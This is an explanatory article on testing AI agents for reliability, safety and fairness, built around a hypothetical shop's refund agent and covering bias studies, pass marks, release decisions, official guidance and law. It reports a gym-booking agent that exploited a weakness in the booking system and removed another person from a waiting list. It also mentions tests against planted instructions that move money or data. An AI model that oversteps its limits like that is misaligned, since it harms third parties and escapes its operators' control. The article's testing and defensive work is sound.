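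Training data can also create a preference. After further training on text full of references to one language-detection service, Qwen3 8B chose that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. That is still below the 20% it would get from an even split.

#### A simple remedy

Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list the tools that could do the job, then had software pick one at random. This reduced the combined bias of GPT-4.1 mini, the only model they report results for, from 0.380 to 0.094. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. If it keeps leaving out the same supplier's tools, that supplier will still be chosen less often than its competitors.

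An even split is also not always the right aim. Tools that do the same job can differ in price, speed and accuracy, and sending a fifth of the shop's parcels with a bad courier doesn't help customers. The shop could set minimum standards, then choose at random among the couriers that meet them. These models are old, so the shop should measure its own agent's choices before adding this step.

### When several agents decide together

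Agents that read each other's work can copy each other's rule violations, and they may pick up each other's biases too.

#### Discussions about credit and income

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 teams of three different models. Twelve teams used 488 census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and eight predicted credit risk for 763 bank customers. The agents discussed each case until they agreed or had completed five rounds. The table shows the difference in accuracy between predictions for men and for women for three of the income teams, each using two forms of discussion.

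| Team | Gaps of the three models alone | Gaps of the team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

The top team had a larger gap than any of its members, and the middle team had a smaller one. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a team's bias can't be predicted from its members' biases, and that companies must test the team as a whole.

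The advice is sound, but the evidence that bias emerges from discussion is weaker than it looks. The top team's gap is about 0.02 larger than its worst member's. If half the records were women's, changing about five decisions would be enough to produce that difference.

The single models had instructions to answer without giving reasons, while the team members had to explain their answers, so some of the difference may come from the explanations rather than the discussion.

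The paper's most striking claim, that teams increased bias up to tenfold, depends on a percentage change from a very small number. In the team with Grok 4, the gap in precision (the share of "high income" predictions that were right) was 0.256, about eleven times Grok's own gap of 0.023. But it was slightly below Claude's gap of 0.277, so the team was no more biased than its most biased member.

Across all the teams, the accuracy gap typically shrank slightly, by 3% for income and 8% for credit, but there were a few large increases. The shop should therefore report a team's gap in percentage points, next to the gap of every member.

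#### Planting a bias to see how far it spreads

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, used a more controlled method. They had agents predict which students would fail a course, secretly instructed some of the agents to favour one sex in borderline cases, and measured how much this bias affected the final result.

Let $b$ be a group's predicted failure rate without the secret instruction and $r$ the rate with it. The strength of the bias is

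$$\text{FBS}=(b_{\text{fav}}-r_{\text{fav}})+(r_{\text{other}}-b_{\text{other}}).$$

If the instruction lowers the favoured group's predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raises the other group's from 30% to 33%, the result is 0.13. Subtracting the original rates removes differences that existed before the instruction.

In the largest team, one agent explained patterns in the data and another made a prediction. A conventional statistical model also made one, which the secret instructions couldn't affect. The team used the statistical model's answer if the two predictions agreed, and a judge agent decided if they didn't. The table gives the results for the mathematics course when the instructions favoured female students:

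| Model | Sum of effects, one biased agent at a time | Effect with all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Bias was greater than the sum of its parts in only two of the five models here, although Wu and colleagues present this as a general finding. The difference for GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error. In a simpler team of two agents, the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum. The test set was also small, with about 79 students.

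The Gemini result still makes sense, because the judge can overrule the predicting agent when only that agent is biased. When only the judge is biased, it decides only the cases where the predictions disagree. When all three are biased, more cases go to the judge, which sides with the biased prediction. The shop could run a similar test by secretly telling one of its agents to favour group 1 and checking whether the others correct it. This would measure how well the team contains a bias, not how biased it is to begin with.

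#### Studies that found no growth

Dividing up the work doesn't always increase bias. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, gave matched pairs of emergency patients to a single agent and to a team of nine. Outcomes differed within 6.9% of pairs with the single agent and 6.1% with the team, a gap well within chance. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model, so newer models may behave differently.

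The team's auditors had more effect on whether anyone noticed the bias. When the auditors had time to review every case, 18.4% of the unequal outcomes went unnoticed. When they could review only one case per round, 43.8% went unnoticed, mainly because the auditors never reached about a third of the cases. Putting risky decisions at the front of the queue raised the share of cases reviewed from 65.6% to 91.7%. Arslan also found that a single agent checking its own decisions almost never objected to them.

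*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) reports the opposite result on bias itself. Bias grew even when each agent showed very little on its own. The paper attributes this to later agents uncritically accepting earlier answers, which can happen only when agents read each other's work.

It couldn't have operated in AgentFairBench, where each decision was a single call to a model. Morla and colleagues found no steady rise in disparity there as the instructions became more elaborate, but they warn that their study was too small to rule one out. Their result also doesn't apply to agents that pass work to each other.

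To find out how using a team of agents affects its own refunds, the shop would have to give the same matched claims to a single agent and to the full team. Both should use the same model and have the same freedom to explain their reasoning, and the shop should run every claim several times.

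## Setting pass marks and deciding on release

Overall scores are a poor basis for deciding whether the shop's customers may use the refund agent, because an agent can pass separate tests of reliability, safety and fairness and still serve one group of customers badly.

### How the three results affect each other

Suppose the agent pays 90% of valid claims in both groups, so the refund gap is zero. In group 1, it always fails on orders that arrived in two parcels, which make up 10% of claims in each group, and always succeeds on the rest. In group 2, it has a 10% chance of failing on any claim, perhaps because many of these customers write in a second language and it sometimes misreads their messages. The average pass^8, the chance that eight runs of the same claim all succeed, is 0.90 in group 1 and 0.43 in group 2.

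The obvious fix then creates a gap in refunds too. If the shop sends all split orders to staff, who handle them correctly, success rises to 100% in group 1 but only to 91% in group 2.

Safety improvements can also widen the gap between groups. The identity tool wrongly rejects 2% of genuine customers in group 1 and 10% in group 2. If the agent skips the identity check in 30% of runs, the check blocks 1.4% of genuine customers in group 1 and 7% in group 2, a gap of 5.6 points. Making the check compulsory removes this safety violation but widens the gap to 8 points. The shop should keep the check and give customers who fail it another way to prove who they are.

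Unfairness is also harder to detect in an erratic agent. Suppose two agents each pay 91% of valid claims under group 1 names and 88% under group 2 names, and each is tested on 500 matched claims. One agent is perfectly steady, so the two names get different decisions on only 3% of claims. The other decides every claim partly by chance, and the names get different decisions on about 19%. If both tests measure the true gap of 3 points, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points for the steady agent and from −0.8 to 6.8 for the erratic one. The shop would need more than six times as many claims to measure the erratic agent's gap as precisely.

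IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance for chatbots and similar software, advises companies to fix inconsistent results before they assess bias. That order makes sense when the fix is easy. But companies shouldn't postpone fairness tests for long, because the inconsistency may affect one group more than others, and they can still measure bias in an inconsistent agent by repeating each test.

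The remedy for all three problems is to report every reliability and safety result by group. This requires enough runs from each group. A test of 3,000 runs with no violations rules out an overall violation rate of 0.1% or higher, but if only 300 of those runs involved group 2, it rules out only rates of 1% or higher for that group.

### Setting the marks

IMDA recommends setting pass marks before testing, so that nobody changes them after seeing the results. But a company may change a mark afterwards if it can justify doing so, for example because it has added another safeguard. Because this exception is easy to abuse, the shop could require a second person to approve any lower mark, and then test the agent again on new claims.

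#### Hard limits for severe harm

For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends "hard gates", which are pass marks that a good score elsewhere can't offset. Its example for illegal content is zero failures on the test set. IMDA acknowledges that a system that passes may still fail in rare cases, so a hard gate also needs a minimum number of runs. If the shop handles 2,000 refunds a month and will tolerate at most two serious violations among them, it needs about 3,000 test runs with no serious violations.

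A general safety score is not enough to decide whether to release an agent. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 test prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. A chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses and pass, although a single failure on a high-stakes topic requires an investigation. A 95% pass mark may be reasonable for awkward answers from a chatbot, but it would allow the refund agent to make 100 unsafe payments a month.

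#### Minimum consistency

The shop requires the lower end of the 95% interval for pass^8 to be at least 0.70 for each group. If it applied this minimum to the measured value instead, an agent could pass a small test by luck.

If there is no obvious absolute pass mark, IMDA suggests comparing the system with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version. Staff could decide the same test claims without seeing the agent's answers, which would give the shop a realistic standard for accuracy. Staff decisions are a less suitable standard for fairness because they may be biased.

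#### The largest acceptable gap

The shop's limit for refunds is a gap of 3 percentage points. To pass, the whole 95% interval must lie within that limit, so an inconclusive test counts as a fail. The number of matched claims that gives an 80% chance of passing is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,(d-\delta^2)}{(m-\delta)^2},$$

where $m$ is the limit, $\delta$ the true gap and $d$ the share of claims on which the two names get different decisions. In the shop's matched test, $d$ was 4.5%. With a limit of 3 points, this gives:

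| True gap | Matched claims needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 880 |
| 1.5 points | 1,560 |
| 2 points | 3,500 |
| 2.5 points | 13,900 |

The shop's test used only 1,000 claims. If the true gap is 1.5 points, the test had about a 61% chance of passing, so the clear result involved some luck. The shop can't know the true gap in advance, but a small trial would help it estimate roughly how many claims to prepare.

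#### Stricter marks with less human review

IMDA's framework for agents describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. The less people check, the better the agent has to be. Suppose the shop wants at most 1% of refund decisions to be wrong after any review. If staff catch a share $r$ of the agent's mistakes, the agent's own error rate can be at most $1\%/(1-r)$:

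| Human review | Mistakes caught | Highest error rate for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every decision | 80% | 5% |
| Staff approve only some decisions | 50% | 2% |
| Staff only observe | 0% | 1% |

The shares of mistakes caught are invented, and the shop would have to measure its own. People tend to approve what a machine proposes, especially when it is usually right, so a reviewer may catch a smaller share of mistakes as the agent improves. IMDA suggests monitoring how often staff override the agent and how quickly they respond. The shop could also put known mistakes in the review queue and count how many of them staff catch for each group.

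In IMDA's starter kit, the choice of fairness measure also depends on whether a person reviews the system's output. In its hiring example, a company whose staff review the recommendations might compare how often the system recommends qualified candidates from each group, a measure called equal opportunity. Without a reviewer, the company might instead compare how often recommendations are correct. For a refund agent, this second measure would be a poor replacement for equal opportunity, because it can differ between groups even when the agent's error rates are identical. Customers who are wrongly refused are also worse off when nobody reviews the refusal, which makes equal opportunity even more important.

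### A release decision for the refund agent

The shop could record its decision on one page. This example covers one version of the agent, handling English-language claims of up to $200 without human approval. All the results are invented, and brackets show 95% intervals.

| Test | Mark set beforehand | Group 1 | Group 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violations in ordinary work | None in 1,500 runs per group | 0 | 0 | Pass |
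| Planted instructions that move money or data | None in 300 adaptive attacks per group | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Double payment after a timeout | None in 300 runs per group | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| pass^8 on valid claims | Lower end at least 0.70 | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | 0.71 (0.65–0.77) | **Fail** |
| Success when tools fail | Lower end at least 80% | 87% (84–90) | 85% (82–88) | Pass |
| Needless hand-overs to staff | Upper end at most 6% | 4% (3–5) | 4% (3–5) | Pass |
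| Full refund within one conversation | Gap of at most 3 points | 91.2% | 89.7% | Pass: gap 1.5 (0.2–2.8) |
| More than one identity check | Gap of at most 5 points | 10% | 28% | **Fail**: gap 18 (15–21) |

Under the release decision, the agent may prepare refunds but not issue them. Staff verify each customer's identity themselves and approve the payment. The developers will repair the identity tool, then repeat all eight tests on new claims.

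Pooling the groups would have hidden the reliability failure, since the combined pass^8 is about 0.79, comfortably above the pass mark. The refund gap alone would not have revealed the problem either, because most customers in group 2 still get their money after a second check.

The identity tool could be causing both failures. The shop can check this by giving the agent the same identity result under both names. If it then changes the tool, it should repeat the safety tests as well as the two failed tests, because a tool that rejects fewer genuine customers might also accept more thieves.

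Delaying the agent's release hurts customers in both groups if staff take a week to pay refunds and make more mistakes than the agent. The shop should therefore compare the agent with the service customers get now rather than with a perfect one. Here, letting the agent prepare refunds saves staff some time without subjecting group 2 to repeated checks.

The shop should also count its attempts. An agent whose true gap is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers make trivial changes and test it ten times on new claims, the chance of at least one pass is about 22%.

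### What official guidance asks for

Singapore has published the most detailed official guidance discussed here. IMDA's framework for agents, updated to version 1.5 in May 2026, recommends testing whether an agent completes its tasks accurately, follows company policy, and uses the right tools in the right order with the right inputs and permissions. It also recommends repeating test runs, testing with errors and unusual cases, and testing agents both individually and together.

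Guidance on fairness is much less developed. IMDA states that existing principles such as fairness still apply but must be "translated in practice for agents". Its list of pre-release tests doesn't include a comparison between groups, so a company could follow it closely without discovering that its agent asks one group to prove their identity twice as often as another.

To test for bias, the January starter kit recommends comparing error rates between groups and changing one attribute in an otherwise identical case, which is the idea behind matched sets. IMDA names ready-made benchmarks for several other risks but none for bias, because the right definition of fairness depends on the use. The kit wasn't written for agents, so its bias tests focus on the final decision, but testers can apply the same methods to identity checks, waiting times and hand-overs.

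In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, promised separate guidelines for testing agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. They appeared on 14 October 2026 as the *Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability*. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026), the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, its decisions and permissions, and whether safeguards work. More than 20 companies that use or test AI contributed, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

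Neither news report mentions comparisons between groups. The new kit may still include them, since the January kit covered bias even though its title also mentioned only "safety and reliability". One incident that officials cited at the launch does raise a question of fairness. An agent booking a gym class for its user found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have counted this as a success.

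In health care, CHAI lists four metrics for fairness and more than thirty for safety and reliability. One of the four is the *predictive parity ratio*, which compares how often positive decisions are correct in each group. For the refund agent, this has the same weakness as IMDA's second hiring measure. Another of the four measures how much an agent's actions over a series of decisions would change if a protected attribute changed. That is closer to what the shop needs, but the suggested limit of 0.05 comes from a study of decision policies trained on past data, which are a different kind of system.

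CHAI sensibly treats its benchmark figures as reference points and tells organisations to set pass marks from local results. For example, none of the 16 agents in one safety benchmark scored above 60%, and CHAI warns against treating 60% as a target. It also distinguishes three kinds of hand-over to staff: those a policy requires, those an agent makes because it is rightly uncertain, and those where staff must finish a task the agent should have completed. Only the last kind counts as a failure. The refund shop should make the same distinction, or it will penalise the agent for handing a $300 claim to staff.

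Australia's standard for government AI systems covers operating conditions in more detail. *Statement 28* requires agencies to test response times under heavy load, introduce faults, try incorrect and harmful inputs, and run extended stress tests. The standard only recommends simulated attacks, but they ought to be compulsory for an agent that reads messages from strangers and can move money.

| Guidance | Reliability | Safety | Fairness | Pass marks |
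|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, agents | Repeated runs, errors, unusual cases | Policy, permissions, human approval | A principle, but not in the list of tests | None in the list of tests |
| IMDA, January kit | Accuracy, repeated runs | Harmful content, leaks, attacks | Group comparisons, changed attributes | Set by each company, with zero failures for some severe harms |
| CHAI | Repeated runs, tool use, noisy conditions | Rule violations, human oversight | Four metrics | Based on local results |
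| *Statement 28* | Heavy load, long runs, extreme conditions | Faults, harmful inputs, optional attacks | Not covered | None |

Companies that lack the skills to run these tests can hire outside testers. Singapore accredited its first five testing firms in October 2026. AsiaOne reports that accreditation lasts a year and covers particular skills, not every kind of AI system. Accreditation applies to the tester, so it doesn't certify that any agent is safe.

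### What the law requires

Most of this guidance is voluntary. Legal duties to test depend mainly on what an agent decides, and they are stricter for decisions about jobs and loans than for those about ordinary refunds.

The EU's AI Act applies its main testing requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Developers must test these systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they set in advance. The systems must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. Developers must also examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act does not set a numerical pass mark or a maximum acceptable gap between groups.

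These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A developer of a hiring agent would still be unwise to wait, because collecting enough cases for each group takes months. An ordinary refund agent is not on the high-risk list.

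New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is more specific. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

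The New York law has no pass mark either. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6, well below the four-fifths warning level, and still comply with the audit requirement, although the figure could support a discrimination claim. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The required figures don't show whether an agent asks some applicants for more evidence or gives different answers when the employer runs it again.

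US federal law prohibits discrimination in employment and lending but doesn't set a test that every AI agent must pass before release. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act allows claims against an employment practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend it to. The employer can defend the practice by showing it is job-related and necessary. The four-fifths ratio is a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, so an agent that meets it with a ratio of 0.85 isn't automatically lawful.

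Since 2025, the federal government has turned away from enforcing liability for unintended disparities. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, and the federal consumer finance regulator has moved to remove this liability from its lending rules. Title VII still imposes it, and workers can bring their own cases. Intentional discrimination in lending also remains illegal.

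Lenders must also tell a rejected applicant the specific main reasons for the decision. An agent's written explanation may not be enough, because it can leave out what actually changed the decision. A lender should test whether the stated reasons affect the result, for example by changing the income figure if the agent cited income.

### Retesting after changes

A release decision applies only to the version the shop tested. IMDA recommends defining in advance which events trigger a new review, such as a different model or tool, a new business setting, worse performance or a change in the law. It suggests a lighter review for small changes such as refined instructions.

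That suggestion is risky for fairness. In Young and Matthews' triage study, an added instruction to ignore demographics made two models' decisions flip far more often. The shop should therefore run a short fixed set of tests after every change, however small, and choose further tests according to what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or more freedom to act alone | All of them |
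| New instructions | Rule violations, pass^8 and matched claims |
| New or repaired tool | Tool failures, safety, and every step that uses the tool, by group |
| New country or type of customer | All of them, with new tasks and a new fairness claim |

CHAI lists a simple measure of preparation for this, the share of decision steps in a workflow that have their own up-to-date tests. If the refund process has five decision steps and the shop has up-to-date tests for four, its coverage is 80%.

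Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. Suppose the shop accepts any version whose success rate is at most one percentage point lower than the last. After five releases, the agent could be five points worse without failing a comparison, so the fixed pass marks have to apply as well.

Suppliers can also change things without telling the shop. A model provider may update its model, or a courier may rename a field in its tracking data. Running the short test set every week, even when the shop has changed nothing, would help catch these changes.

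### Gradual release and monitoring

IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually by limiting who can use them, which tools they have or which systems they can reach. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, did this with AI coding assistants. In October 2025, it gave them only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It prepared central monitoring during that phase, before extending access to other agencies.

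The refund shop could start with 5% of its claims, or 100 a month. It should choose them at random. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, which is sensible for a coding assistant but could leave out the shop's customers who have the most trouble with the identity check.

A first month without a serious violation would be weak evidence of safety, because after 100 refunds the true rate could still be about 3%. At the 0.1% the shop will tolerate, a violation would occur only once every ten months on average. A small release is mainly useful for limiting the damage and revealing common problems that the test environment missed.

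During use, IMDA recommends automatic alerts for events such as an attempt at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. Each alert should have a planned response. For the shop, this could mean:

- **Review the same day:** a customer has to verify their identity three times.
- **Pause the agent until a person has looked:** two refunds go out for one order.
- **Switch to staff entirely:** money reaches an account that didn't pay for the order.

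Gaps between groups are harder to monitor because live claims have no answer key. Staff could decide a random sample of claims themselves, without seeing the agent's decisions. The sample must include refused claims and conversations that customers abandoned. The shop also may not know customers' ethnicity, and guessing it from surnames introduces errors that usually make a gap look smaller.

Live monitoring is slow, even if staff check every claim and make no mistakes. Suppose the shop gets 2,000 valid claims a month and about 90% of them succeed. If half come from each group, the shop would need about seven weeks of claims for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between the groups. If only a tenth come from group 2, it would need more than four months.

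The shop can get an answer sooner by running its matched claims through a copy of the live agent each month. Those claims will go out of date as products and customers change, so staff should add new ones based on problems from live use. For example, when a customer complains that the agent refused a valid claim, staff can remove the personal details, write copies of the claim under names from each group and add the set to the next test.
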